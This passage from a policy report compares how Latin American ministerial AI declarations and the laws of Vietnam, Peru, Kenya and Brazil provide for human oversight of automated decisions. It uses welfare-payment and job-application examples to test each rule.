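An update to the Convention could close some of these gaps. Diallo, in *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention*, welcomes the treaty as a step towards common African rules but argues that states need to keep updating it. For human oversight, the most useful amendments would be a definition of "solely" automated decisions that includes those a person merely signs off, and a right to have a person reconsider the decision. Grids, weapons and AI agents would need a separate instrument, because a data protection treaty is poorly suited to regulating machines that process no personal data.

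## The Santiago Declaration of 2023 and the summits that followed

Latin American and Caribbean ministers named human oversight in their first common text on AI, the *Declaración de Santiago*. The African Union did not do so nine months later. The declaration uses the phrase "la supervisión y decisión humana" ("human oversight and decision") twice, but neither use obliges a government to have anyone check an AI system. The declaration that ministers adopted in Montevideo a year later does not repeat the phrase.

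Several titles in this process are easy to confuse. Researchers issued a Montevideo declaration in March 2023, and ministers issued another in October 2024. A ministerial conference on the information society issued a separate *Declaración de Santiago*, dated 8 November 2024. Two Santo Domingo declarations date from 2026, one on AI from June and one on digital government from October. The October declaration mainly concerns digital identity and data exchange between public systems, according to *Más de 20 países aprueban Declaración Ministerial de SD*.

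### Two mentions of oversight and a reference to UNESCO

The Santiago text has 14 opening paragraphs, 11 proclamations and a short list of decisions. In the ninth paragraph the ministers "underline" ("subrayamos") a demand for policies and laws framed by human rights principles, and they name 13 such principles. Human oversight and decision is eighth, between data protection and information security. The order roughly follows UNESCO's *Recommendation*, so this position means little. The ministers call the principles the starting point for public policy on AI, but they do not assign anyone to put them into practice.

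In the second proclamation, the signatories "acuerdan iniciar un análisis" (agree to begin an analysis) of whether they need new legal frameworks for AI. This analysis "debería considerar" (should consider) the human rights principles, which again include human oversight and decision. The next sentence uses the stronger "debe" (must). It requires the analysis to consider all the principles and to balance the need to control AI's risks through rules set in advance, but it omits what this need should be balanced against. A fragment about building a regional innovation ecosystem follows, so the drafters presumably meant innovation to be the other side of the balance.

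A social security ministry could satisfy this proclamation by commissioning a study of whether welfare software needs a new law, including a page on human oversight in it, and concluding that existing law is enough. An officer who approves the software's recommendations with one click would still have no more time or authority than before.

The word "decisión" suggests that a person decides, as in a human-in-the-loop arrangement, rather than merely watches. But the ministers took the phrase from a UNESCO clause that lets people cede control in limited contexts as long as the choice to do so remains theirs. On that reading, a minister who chose to let software stop payments would already have made the human decision. The Santiago Declaration does not define the term or mention overriding or halting a system. The closest it comes is the ministers' hope that human rights law and UNESCO's principles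 will help to "correct" AI's negative effects on people and society.

The first proclamation could be more useful to officials. In it, countries "tendrán en cuenta" (will take into account) UNESCO's principles when they design AI policies. That wording is firmer than "should consider", though a government can still take a principle into account and then decide against it. The proclamation also brings in UNESCO's whole clause, including the rule that a person takes the final decision where the result is hard to reverse. The ministers add two UNESCO tools, a method for assessing a country's readiness for AI and the *Ethical Impact Assessment*.

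### What worried the ministers in Santiago

The ministers saw risks to work, privacy, personal data and democracy, as well as a risk of new inequalities. They warned that without safeguards, AI could reinforce discrimination, gender bias and divisions within and between countries. They called for monitoring of AI's effects on workers, especially young people, and for better governance of the data used to train AI systems. They also wanted more investment, shared computing power and home-grown solutions.

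The ministers linked their concerns about culture and economic dependence. They wanted AI designed "para y con" (for and with) the people of the region, who should take part in research instead of serving as "meros productores de datos en bruto" (mere producers of raw data) or labelling data by hand for little return. They also complained that developing countries had been absent from or badly represented in intergovernmental talks on managing technology worldwide.

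In the eighth proclamation, the ministers favour coordinated positions on AI, with a view to "autonomía e independencia en la toma de decisiones" (autonomy and independence in decision-making). Here, autonomy belongs to the countries. The text clearly expresses the idea of sovereignty, although it does not use the word "soberanía".

The ministers gave states the main role in regulating technology, calling them "actores privilegiados" (the best-placed actors). Under ASEAN's approach, by contrast, the company rates its own system and picks its own level of supervision. The ministers addressed companies more briefly, saying that whoever designs, develops or uses AI should carry out due diligence to identify its harmful effects and then prevent, reduce or repair them. They called this a minimum ethical framework and tied it to each country's own laws. For the welfare software, due diligence would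 mean that the supplier and the ministry test for false matches before anyone loses a payment, which would help claimants more than the phrase about oversight.

In the tenth paragraph, the ministers wrote of AI that "muchos escenarios son aún impensados" (many scenarios are as yet unthought of) and called it imperative to anticipate them with the best available evidence and in dialogue with scientists. A government could use this passage to justify research into loss of control, but the text does not name that danger, unlike the Bletchley Declaration, which Brazil and Chile signed at a British summit the following week. The text refers to safety only in general terms. The principles include "seguridad y protección" (safety and security), and the first proclamation calls for "safe, ethical and responsible" use.

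Portus' *La Inteligencia Artificial (IA) en los puertos de América Latina* (2023) lists the declaration's twenty signatories as Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela. These governments are far apart politically, and they probably found it easier to agree on a long list of principles they did not have to apply than on one specific rule.

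### The researchers' declaration of March 2023

Some of the most distinctive wording in the Santiago Declaration came from outside government. On 10 March 2023, researchers at KHIPU, a Latin American meeting on AI, issued the Montevideo Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Latin America. No state adopted it. Seven months later, the ministers in Santiago credited it in two footnotes, one for the passage on raw data and low-value labelling and the other for a passage on respecting cultural differences and not reinforcing stereotypes.

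The ministers therefore drew on the region's own researchers for culture and labour, and on UNESCO for human oversight. This may help explain why the oversight wording seems imported. Nobody adapted it to a regional case, whereas the passage on data labelling describes work that people in the region do.

### Cartagena: models in Spanish and Portuguese

Colombia hosted ministers on 8 and 9 August 2024, between the first two summits on AI ethics. They met partly to prepare for the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement due that September. The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) names 17 countries. Fourteen had signed in Santiago, and Curaçao, Guyana and Panama were new. El Salvador, Jamaica, Mexico, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Venezuela were missing. Cuba entered a reservation because one paragraph thanked organisations that do not represent every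 country in the region.

Clauses 5.1 to 5.14 cover education, governance and the conditions for developing AI. They do not contain the terms "supervisión humana" (human oversight) or "soberanía" (sovereignty), and they do not refer to autonomy. The governments repeatedly promise to promote or exchange things such as good practice, training or computing capacity. On safety, they want people to develop and use AI in a way that is "segura, inclusiva y ética y responsable" (safe, inclusive, ethical and responsible).

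In Cartagena the ministers went beyond Santiago in one clause, under which they would exchange good practice for building "general-purpose and advanced" models in Spanish and Portuguese, using data that reflects the region's cultures. Bengio and colleagues have such systems in mind when they discuss loss of control. The ministers treated them as something the region should learn to build, and attached no particular safety measures. They did ask, in the governance clauses, that international rules on AI take account of the region's gaps in access, talent, data, infrastructure and regulatory capacity.

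### Montevideo: a roadmap and digital sovereignty

The second summit on AI ethics, on 3 and 4 October 2024, was mostly about organisation. Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024) reported 20 participating countries. The OECD's catalogue entry *Declaración de Santiago* lists 15 of them: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay.

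In the *Declaración de Montevideo* the ministers committed to AI "centrada en el ser humano" (centred on the human being) and on people's well-being and dignity, but did not mention human oversight. Like ASEAN's principle of human-centricity, this wording gives nobody the power to overrule a system. Safety appears once, alongside ethics and equity, among the fields that AI affects.

Sovereignty, by contrast, got its first explicit mention. The ministers stressed that a common roadmap could strengthen "la soberanía digital de nuestra región" (our region's digital sovereignty) and the region's development. They also emphasised each country's power to set policy according to its own interests and priorities. The two aims can conflict, since bargaining as a region requires countries to give up some of that freedom.

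The ministers gave the roadmap five priority areas: governance and regulation, skills and jobs, vulnerable groups, the environment and climate, and infrastructure. Each area comes with products and activities, which the declaration does not list. Guidance on human oversight could fit under governance and regulation, and a rule for welfare software under the protection of vulnerable groups. But the ministers did not single out either, so a government reading only the declaration would find no reason to start with either.

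The ministers may have seen no need to repeat a principle they had already endorsed. They credited Santiago with laying the foundations and described the support of UNESCO and CAF as in line with the UNESCO *Recommendation*. Besides human oversight, they left out explainability, transparency and accountability. Still, the omissions were selective, because the ministers addressed sovereignty, the environment and vulnerable groups individually.

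### Santo Domingo: from planning to a playbook

The Dominican Republic was supposed to host the third summit on 2 and 3 October 2025, according to Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025). It took place on 25 and 26 June 2026 instead, with more than 20 delegations. EIN Presswire's *Caribbean Voices Shape the Future of Ethical AI at Regional Summit* mentions Anguilla, Aruba, Barbados, Curaçao, Jamaica, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. CNC TV Granma's *Participa Cuba en Cumbre Ministerial sobre Ética de la IA* reports on Cuba's delegation.

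The resulting Santo Domingo Declaration approves a roadmap for 2026 and 2027 with the same five areas as before. The OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), a catalogue summary, describes this as a move from planning to active implementation and lists what governments should promote:

- a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI;
- a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation incidents;
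- an open online course on including gender perspectives in AI policy;
- a regional standard for data infrastructure;
- studies and workshops on infrastructure and on data sandboxes, which are controlled settings for testing uses of data.

None of these is a human check on an AI system. The passage on "governance and oversight" in the OECD summary describes a working group that follows the roadmap's progress. The summary shows where the ministers put their practical effort, but it may omit a principle they repeated from UNESCO, so it cannot establish that the declaration leaves out human oversight.

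Disinformation is an understandable priority because the region has frequent elections and uses social networks heavily, according to Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics for Latin America (*Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, SciDev.Net, 2026). Luciana Benotti, a specialist in language models at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, adds that there is no mathematical way to separate a generative model's true output from its false output. This makes human checking more important, and she worries about schools and newsrooms that adopt such tools without careful thought. A playbook for disinformation incidents would not specify who in a newsroom must check a draft before publication.

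Training is the part of the agenda most likely to help people who supervise AI. Participating states agreed that one of the region's greatest challenges is to strengthen people's ability to understand and use AI responsibly, according to EIN Presswire's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap*, a copy of UNESCO's account. They wanted better training for public officials, court staff, judges, teachers and journalists, among others. A trained welfare officer would be more likely to notice that the tax record belongs to someone else, and a trained judge would know which logs to ask for. But training won't help much if the officer lacks the power to reject the recommendation or the ministry keeps no logs.

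The host government came closer to addressing human oversight in its speeches. Edgar Batista, who runs the Dominican government's technology office, argued that states will adopt AI in any case and that the open questions concern its governance, including "cuál es el mecanismo de supervisión y control" (what the mechanism of supervision and control is). Vice-President Raquel Peña announced that the president would approve a national code of ethics by decree within days. Diario Libre's *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética* (2026) reports that the code covers how public bodies develop, buy and introduce AI, and that more than 100 organisations contributed to it. If the code required suppliers to include an override, it would help Dominican claimants more than the regional declarations do.

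### Four declarations compared

The table gives the wording of each declaration. The Santo Domingo entries come from the OECD summary, except in the last column, which follows a Uruguayan researcher's interpretation.

| Declaration | Human oversight | Autonomy | Safety | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago, October 2023 | "Supervisión y decisión humana", twice, in lists of principles | Autonomy of countries in decisions on AI | "Safety and security" as a principle; "safe" use | Word absent |
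| Cartagena, August 2024 | None in clauses 5.1 to 5.14 | None in those clauses | "Safe" development and use | None in those clauses |
| Montevideo, October 2024 | None; AI "centred on the human being" | Each country's power to set its own policies | One of the fields that AI affects | "Digital sovereignty" as an aim of the roadmap |
| Santo Domingo, June 2026 | None in the summary | None in the summary | None in the summary; focus on disinformation | Word absent, according to Lecumberry |

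After 2023, the explicit wording on oversight weakened from a listed principle to a reference to UNESCO. Sovereignty was implicit in Santiago, explicit in Montevideo and, according to Federico Lecumberry, missing from Santo Domingo. Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at the University of the Republic in Uruguay and a member of KHIPU's steering committee, did not attend the Santo Domingo summit. He considers sovereignty a key concept because it means using knowledge that the region produces for itself.

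His criticism complicates the idea that governments in the region simply replaced oversight with sovereignty. By 2026 neither word was prominent in their common AI agenda. Cooperation on narrower problems had grown, along with the organisation to carry it out.

### The council that remained a working group

The Chile-led working group created in Santiago was meant as a step towards an intergovernmental council on AI. The ministers asked the group to meet in the first half of 2024 and promised that each country would name a contact person. The council's purpose was to strengthen regional capacity. The decision would not have let it inspect systems or rule on complaints, so even a functioning council would not have provided the institutional oversight that a regulator does.

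The ministers' later plans leave out the council. In Cartagena they mentioned only the working group. In Montevideo they made that group a permanent forum for dialogue, told it to draft its own terms of reference and moved its leadership from Chile to Uruguay. UNESCO and CAF offered to act as its technical secretariat. In Santo Domingo the ministers made it a permanent coordinating body that monitors the roadmap. The Dominican Republic took over the presidency for 2026 and 2027, as DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports.

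*Unpacking the Declaración de Santiago*, a blog post by the AI auditing company BABL AI, mentions efforts to bring a regional council into operation after the Montevideo summit but gives no government, date or step. No account of the Santo Domingo summit mentions a council. The governments appear to have let the working group take the council's place, although they have not announced abandoning the plan.

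A working group costs little, and countries can take part without ratifying anything. But continuity is hard to maintain, because the work moves to another capital whenever the presidency does. The third summit's delay showed this problem. The ministers had made the summits annual in Montevideo, but almost 21 months passed before the next one. They adopted the annual rule again in Santo Domingo.

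### Deadlines, money and duties

Governments and their backers mainly wanted a stronger voice abroad. InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a Chilean government agency's account of the Santiago meeting, describes the aim as a common voice on regulation and governance. CAF hoped the region could act "como un bloque" (as a bloc) on AI policy. It also wanted countries at different levels of digital maturity to identify and manage risks quickly, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo. At the 2026 summit Anne Lemaistre, who directs UNESCO's regional office in Havana, linked shared infrastructure, talent and rules to Latin American digital sovereignty. Christian Asinelli of CAF said AI brings both opportunity and risk.

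A declaration works reasonably well for these purposes, since a bloc needs agreed positions more than enforcement. Oversight requires more, because a principle about human decision-making helps nobody until an office changes how it works. That change requires someone with a duty to make it, a deadline and a budget.

The texts of 2023 and 2024 offered little of this. The Santiago text set a date for only one task, the working group's meeting. In Montevideo the ministers thanked UNESCO and CAF for offering technical and financial help but named no sum. The Santo Domingo roadmap is more specific, with a 12-month horizon for implementation and countable outputs. By mid-2027 it should be possible to check whether the playbook, the course and the data standard exist. The OECD summary mentions no budget and no consequence for a government that does nothing.

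Thirty civil society and academic organisations took up these gaps around the 2026 summit. They consulted one another through a survey, an online seminar and a meeting in Santo Domingo on 24 June, and addressed the result to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that July. In Globethics' *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026) they count the ministerial declarations among the region's strengths, and then ask for much of what those declarations lack:

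- "supervisión humana significativa" (meaningful human oversight) throughout an AI system's life cycle, with independent audits;
- human oversight of systems that affect people's jobs;
- binding international instruments, including ratification of the Council of Europe's convention on AI;
- bans without exceptions on systems that are incompatible with human rights;
- a binding right for civil society and universities to take part in governance, and to request an audit where risks are serious;
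- measurable targets and stable funding, partly from the developers of the most advanced models.

The African Commission also uses the word "meaningful". The list pairs the principle with people who could enforce it. For example, if a university could request an audit of the welfare software, someone outside the ministry would find out that the officers never reject a recommendation. The organisations took this to the United Nations as well as to their own governments, whose regional commitments have so far been voluntary.

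There is a case for the softer approach. The region receives only about 1.12% of the world's investment in AI, according to an index that Globethics cites. On a separate index of AI policy and democratic values, Uruguay scores 10 points and Venezuela 3. A single set of duties for every country would be too demanding for the weakest administrations or too light for the strongest. Burbano warns that countries often adopt the technology faster than their institutions can learn to regulate it. She does not want governance to slow innovation, and she judges the declarations by how many countries turn them into concrete policy rather than by the number of documents produced.

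On that test the record is mixed. Ministers encouraged the use of UNESCO's readiness assessment in both Santiago and Montevideo, and Globethics reports that at least 14 countries and territories had completed one by 2026. UNESCO promotes the assessment worldwide, so only part of the credit belongs to the summits. The assessment also only identifies gaps, so a country can learn that it has no rule on human review and still not adopt one.

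Binding duties would also be harder to agree on. On 3 November 2026 ministers from the Ibero-American community, which includes Spain and Portugal, launched an alliance in Madrid to promote safe, responsible and people-centred AI and strengthen the region's digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty. Their declaration has 13 priorities, according to El Día's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). Argentina and Paraguay, which had both signed in Santiago and Cartagena, dissociated themselves, as Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) reports. A regional treaty that required an override for each high-risk system would probably lose more governments than this declaration of priorities did. For now, claimants in the region have to look for that protection in their own country's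 law.

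## National laws and bills: Vietnam, Peru, Brazil and Kenya

Vietnam and Peru now have binding, AI-specific rules on human oversight. Kenya relies on a clause about automated decisions in its data protection law. Brazil has a weaker clause of the same kind and a much more detailed AI bill.

A hiring example shows how far each country's protection reaches. Suppose a supermarket chain receives 2,000 applications for 40 jobs. Its software scores them all and rejects the lowest 1,500 before anyone reads them. A recruiter then reads the other 500, with the score beside each name. One rejected applicant lost points because the software treated the two years she spent caring for her father as unemployment, and she wants a person to review her application. The recruiter would need the power to overrule a score, and someone at the chain would need the power to withdraw the software if it penalises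 all carers this way.

### Vietnam: a broad principle and a short list

Vietnam's AI law passed the National Assembly on 10 December 2025 and took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 4, in the government portal's English translation (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), requires "human oversight and the capacity of human intervention over all decisions and actions" of AI systems. No ASEAN text goes that far. A system in the ASEAN Guide's human-out-of-the-loop category, with no option of override, would breach this principle even if its decisions were trivial. The law does not apply to AI used solely for defence, security or cryptography.

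Article 7 prohibits obstructing, disabling or falsifying the human oversight mechanisms that the law provides for. Neither the ASEAN Guide nor Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains this prohibition. An engineer who removed an override function to speed up a system would clearly break the rule. A manager who gave a clerk 30 seconds per file might also break it, but an inspector would have to argue that the time limit obstructs oversight.

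The detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them and intervene, and deployers must preserve the ability to intervene during use. A government decree in force since May requires both to maintain the necessary mechanisms, according to Nam Dương's newspaper legal column, *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* Neither text defines "intervention", so a deployer could argue that a telephone line to the supplier is enough. The EU's article, by contrast, lists the power to disregard an output and to halt the system.

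The law is clearer about who can stop a system after something has gone wrong. In a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can order a suspension or recall. An event that only poses a risk of significant harm counts as a serious incident. Vietnam goes further here than ASEAN, whose definition of an incident would exclude a mere warning sign.

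The prime minister's list of high-risk systems took effect on 15 August 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) breaks down its 46 entries as 31 in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in judicial proceedings. None concerns hiring, and the firm stresses that a system must fit one of the listed descriptions, so the supermarket's software would not qualify. Its supplier has no specific duty to build in an override, and the rejected applicant can rely only on the general principle in Article 4. If the software also interviewed applicants by chat, it would have to tell them they were talking to a machine.

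Both healthcare entries concern surgical robots and similar equipment, so the diagnosis aid that ASEAN uses to illustrate human-in-the-loop is missing as well.

### When a signature takes a system off the list

Roughly two-thirds of the entries on Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems apply only if the system acts without human approval or supervision. According to the text in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), lending software is high-risk if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves the loan, and the amount reaches a threshold set by the central bank. Software that only advises the officer is not on the list.

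This gives banks a reason to keep people involved, which is presumably the intention. But the oversight duties also end as soon as a person signs, so a bank that hires a clerk to confirm the software's decisions no longer needs a conformity assessment, and its supplier no longer has to design the product so that the clerk can intervene effectively. Automation bias is most likely to be a problem when a person only confirms the software's decisions, and the EU's draft guidance on hiring software would not automatically exempt that arrangement.

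Because of the word "independent", the central bank could decide that a clerk who sees only the software's result has not independently approved anything, and that the system therefore stays on the list. The entries for traffic signals and airport slots use similar wording, but others require only "confirmation" or "approval", which a single click might satisfy.

The section on ethnic and religious affairs lists software that automatically stops or recovers benefit payments on suspicion of fraud, without an independent check beforehand. An accredited outside body must certify such software before anyone uses it. The entry does not cover a welfare office that stops payments under other programmes, even if the office uses the same software.

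Article 27, however, applies to all public bodies. It bars AI from replacing the authority of the official who takes a decision, and makes that official responsible for reviewing the system's results. An agency that runs a high-risk system, or one with a significant impact on people's rights, must also publish an assessment that covers its capacity for human oversight, with exceptions for secrets and personal data. The welfare officer who approves recommendations with one click is therefore required to read the file, though the law does not specify how much time she should have to do so.

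### Vietnam's penalties and deadlines

Breaches can lead to administrative penalties, criminal prosecution and claims for compensation. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer still has to pay, and can then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer. This liability gives deployers a financial reason to choose systems they can control. Hiring software is not on the high-risk list, so a rejected applicant would have to prove that someone broke the law.

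The law leaves the size of administrative fines to the government. A decree on the digital technology industry sets a maximum of VND200 million (US$7,830) for organisations, according to VietnamPlus' *Fines of up to 200 million VND for violations in digital technology*. Most of the violations it lists involve matters such as industry data and false applications for state support. The closest to human oversight is abusing digital technology activities to infringe people's rights, and a missing override probably would not count. VietnamPlus says the decree takes effect on 22 November 2026, while Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) says 22 December.

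Fines may increase, because a bill before the National Assembly would raise the general maximum for administrative violations by organisations to VND3 billion, according to SGGP's *NA to scrutinise laws on data security, e-identification and authentication*. A separate draft law on data security provides for human intervention in automated decisions. It could help the job applicant more than the AI law does, depending on which decisions it covers.

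Systems already running when the law took effect have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. The authorities can suspend a system before its deadline if it poses a risk of serious harm.

### Peru: the power to stop, correct or invalidate

Peru has the clearest wording of the four countries on what the person in charge must be able to do. Congress passed Law 31814 in July 2023 to promote AI for economic and social development. The government issued the detailed rules two years later in the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (2025). They entered into force in January 2026, according to the law firm Osterling's *Entra en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

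Human oversight is one of the guiding principles of Peru's AI regulation, which states that human intervention is necessary to correct, modify or stop AI systems. Articles 28 and 31 make this a duty for public bodies and private companies that use high-risk systems. Their staff must be trained to avoid being biased by the system's results and must be able to "detener, corregir o invalidar" (stop, correct or invalidate) its decisions.

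These two conditions cover most of what the welfare officer needs. Peru classes software that decides on access to social programmes as high-risk, and the oversight duty expressly covers decisions on access to basic programmes and services. National ministries have had to comply since September 2026, so an officer in one of them should know about automation bias and be able to reject a recommendation to stop a payment. Like the EU's Article 14, the regulation does not guarantee her enough time.

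Regional governments have until September 2027 to comply, and larger municipalities until September 2028. Compliance is optional for the smallest municipalities, "de acuerdo a sus recursos y capacidades" (according to their resources and capacities). These allowances are realistic, but a claimant's protection will depend on which office handles her case.

It is less clear whether Peru requires human oversight of AI used in hiring. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that determines the selection, evaluation, hiring or dismissal of workers. However, the oversight duty applies to high-risk systems whose decisions could have a significant impact in health, education, justice, finance, and access to basic programmes and services, a list that does not mention employment. DLA Piper's *Regulation governing the use of artificial intelligence in Peru* nevertheless advises that AI in recruitment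 requires human oversight. *IA en el Perú* (2025), by the Peruvian digital rights group Hiperderecho, presents the listed sectors as examples of high-impact decisions, so on that reading the duty could also cover hiring.

The wording favours a narrower reading, since the article does not present the sectors as examples. But the general principle applies to every AI system, and it would be odd to class hiring software as high-risk and then exempt it from the main safeguard. The supermarket should assume it needs a recruiter who can overrule the scores. The government could remove the doubt by adding one word to the article.

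The applicant gains little for now either way, because private companies that use AI in employment have until September 2027 to comply. After that, the chain would have to explain the key criteria behind a decision that affects human rights, in language she can understand. She could then learn that the software had counted her years as a carer against her. Small companies also get extra time, and energy companies have until September 2028.

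Peru bans AI with autonomous lethal capacity that takes decisions without human oversight in civilian settings. Systems that are hard to supervise can also count as high-risk there if they put life, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Vietnam's decree similarly includes the degree of automation and the capacity for human supervision among its risk criteria, according to the law firm Viet An Law. Under ASEAN's method, by contrast, a deployer rates the risk before asking whether human involvement is feasible, so a system that cannot be supervised need not move up a tier.

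### Peru's duty has no fine of its own

Peru's rules have weak enforcement provisions. The digital government secretariat supervises compliance and may ask for information and issue recommendations or technical alerts. If a public body breaches the rules, the secretariat reports the officials to the comptroller general. If it learns that a company may have violated fundamental rights or other laws, it passes the case to the competent authority. The regulation does not set a fine for failing to provide human oversight or empower the secretariat to order a company to switch a system off.

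The applicant could complain through a government website or go to the data protection authority, which can punish breaches of data protection law. The authority could act if the chain had misused her personal data, but perhaps not if the chain's only fault was that nobody could overrule the software. A bill submitted to the Congreso de la República would make breaches of the AI law and its regulation punishable under the existing rules for each sector. The secretariat that supervises AI also has to promote it, which may make it reluctant to enforce the law.

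Public bodies must carry out an impact assessment before they develop or introduce a high-risk system. For companies the assessment is voluntary, though it may earn them official recognition. The supermarket could therefore lawfully introduce its software without testing how it treats carers.

### Kenya: a right to a second decision

Kenya's older and narrower rule is Section 35 of the Data Protection Act of 2019, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or significantly affects them. The duty falls on whoever controls or processes the personal data, whether or not the software counts as AI. The right would cover the supermarket's applicant, since no human read her application and she lost the chance of a job.

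Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary to enter into a contract, authorised by another law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's consent. The supermarket could try to use the first by arguing that it could not otherwise handle 2,000 applications, or the third by putting a consent box on its form. A strict regulator should resist both, because sorting applications by machine is convenient rather than necessary, and a jobseeker who cannot apply without ticking the box has not consented freely.

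The Act's protections after an automated decision are more valuable. The organisation must notify the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that a machine alone made the decision. The person can then ask it to reconsider, or to take a new decision that is not solely automated. The Malabo Convention gives no explicit right to either. This is the most useful of the four rules for a rejected applicant, because she can challenge the decision without first having to suspect that software made it.

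Section 35 does not protect the 500 applicants whose files the recruiter read, even if she followed the scores without thinking. The Act also gives no employee the power to override or stop the system. If the software penalises every carer, each must ask for a new decision unless the Data Commissioner intervenes.

The Commissioner can fine an organisation up to 5 million shillings or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. The limit is therefore 5 million shillings for any company with a turnover above 500 million. A big supermarket chain might find a fine cheaper than paying people to read 1,500 applications in every recruitment round.

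### Brazil: a detailed bill and a weaker law

Brazil already has a rule comparable to Kenya's. Article 20 of its data protection law, the LGPD, lets people request a review of decisions made solely by software, including decisions about their professional profile. The review does not have to be done by a person, because President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a clause in 2019 that would have required it. An employer could therefore answer a job applicant's request by running the application through another program.

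Bill 2338/2023 would go much further. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in May 2023, based on a draft by a commission of jurists. The introduced text classes recruitment software as high-risk. It requires that the people overseeing such systems be able to reverse a result and interrupt the system, among other things. These requirements closely follow Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which was then still a proposal. The bill would also give people affected by AI a right to contest decisions and ask for human review.

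In addition, the 2023 text requires meaningful human involvement and a final human decision where the result is irreversible, hard to reverse, or a danger to life or physical integrity. This requirement closely resembles paragraph 26 of UNESCO's *Recommendation*. The previous requirement would give the recruiter the tools to overrule the software, while this one would require her to make the gravest decisions herself. It would probably not cover a rejected job application, since the applicant can apply elsewhere.

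Brazil's Senate approved a revised AI bill in December 2024 that kept recruitment among the high-risk uses. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which can amend it. It will become law only if the Chamber approves it and the president signs it. Until then, job applicants have only the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law. The bill would allow fines of up to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infringement, the same maximum as under the LGPD.

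### The four compared

| | Vietnam | Peru | Kenya | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | AI law, in force since March 2026 | Law 31814 (2023); regulation in force since January 2026 | Data Protection Act 2019, section 35 | Bill 2338/2023; the Senate approved it in December 2024 |
| Who bears the duty | Providers and deployers | Public bodies; private developers and deployers | Organisations that control or process personal data | Suppliers and deployers |
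| Which systems | Principle: all. Detailed duties: 46 listed types | Principle: all. Detailed duty: high-risk systems in certain sectors | Any that decide alone about a person, with exceptions | High-risk systems, including recruitment |
| Must the overseer be able to override or stop? | Must be able to "intervene", which the law does not define | Yes: stop, correct or invalidate | No, but the person can demand a new decision | Yes, in the 2023 text |
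| Penalty | Administrative, criminal and civil; no specific fine for missing oversight in the law | Referral to other authorities; no fine of its own | Up to 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | Up to 2% of Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million |
| Applicant rejected unseen | General principle only | Probably covered, from September 2027 | Notice, and a new decision on request | Human review, if the bill becomes law |

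As of late 2026, Kenya's Act does the most for applicants. It is the oldest of these texts and the only one whose oversight rule does not mention AI. Peru's regulation does the most for the people who operate a system. The two approaches would work well together, because an applicant's right to a new decision means little if the recruiter cannot change the result, and even a recruiter with full powers may never learn of a mistake in an application she did not read.

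### Where the models came from

The regional texts had no visible influence on these rules, largely because of timing in Kenya, Brazil and Peru. Kenya passed its Act in 2019, five years before the African Union's strategy. Pacheco introduced the Brazilian bill, and Peru's Congress passed its law, months before ministers met in Santiago in October 2023. Only Vietnam's law and Peru's regulation came late enough to draw on a regional text.

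Vietnam had endorsed the ASEAN Guide, but its law does not mention ASEAN or use the guide's loop categories or its matrix of probability and severity. Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* finds that the EU AI Act considerably influenced the law, which takes many concepts directly from it. Baker McKenzie (2026) also notes the resemblance, but warns of many discrepancies and vague points that the government still has to clarify. One of the largest discrepancies is in the lists of high-risk systems, where the EU includes recruitment and Vietnam does not. Vietnam's science and technology minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, described the principle behind the law in terms closer to UNESCO's, saying that ultimate responsibility in critical social matters must remain with humans (VietnamPlus).

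Peru had signed the Santiago Declaration, but its 2025 regulation cites neither the declaration nor UNESCO. It refers instead to the OECD's ethical principles and to international technical standards. Its bans on manipulative techniques and on predicting crimes from personality profiles resemble the EU's, as do its high-risk uses and its treatment of the risk that a system's results may sway staff. The declaration may still have made the subject familiar to officials in Lima.

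Kenya's section 35 follows Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and its procedure for notifying people and reconsidering decisions closely resembles the one in Britain's Data Protection Act of 2018. Yilma and Mutung'u's warning against copying Europe therefore applies here, though the borrowed clause serves Kenyan job applicants fairly well. Local capacity is the greater difficulty, because the right depends on a regulator with enough staff to detect employers who never notify applicants.

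### Scoring human oversight across countries

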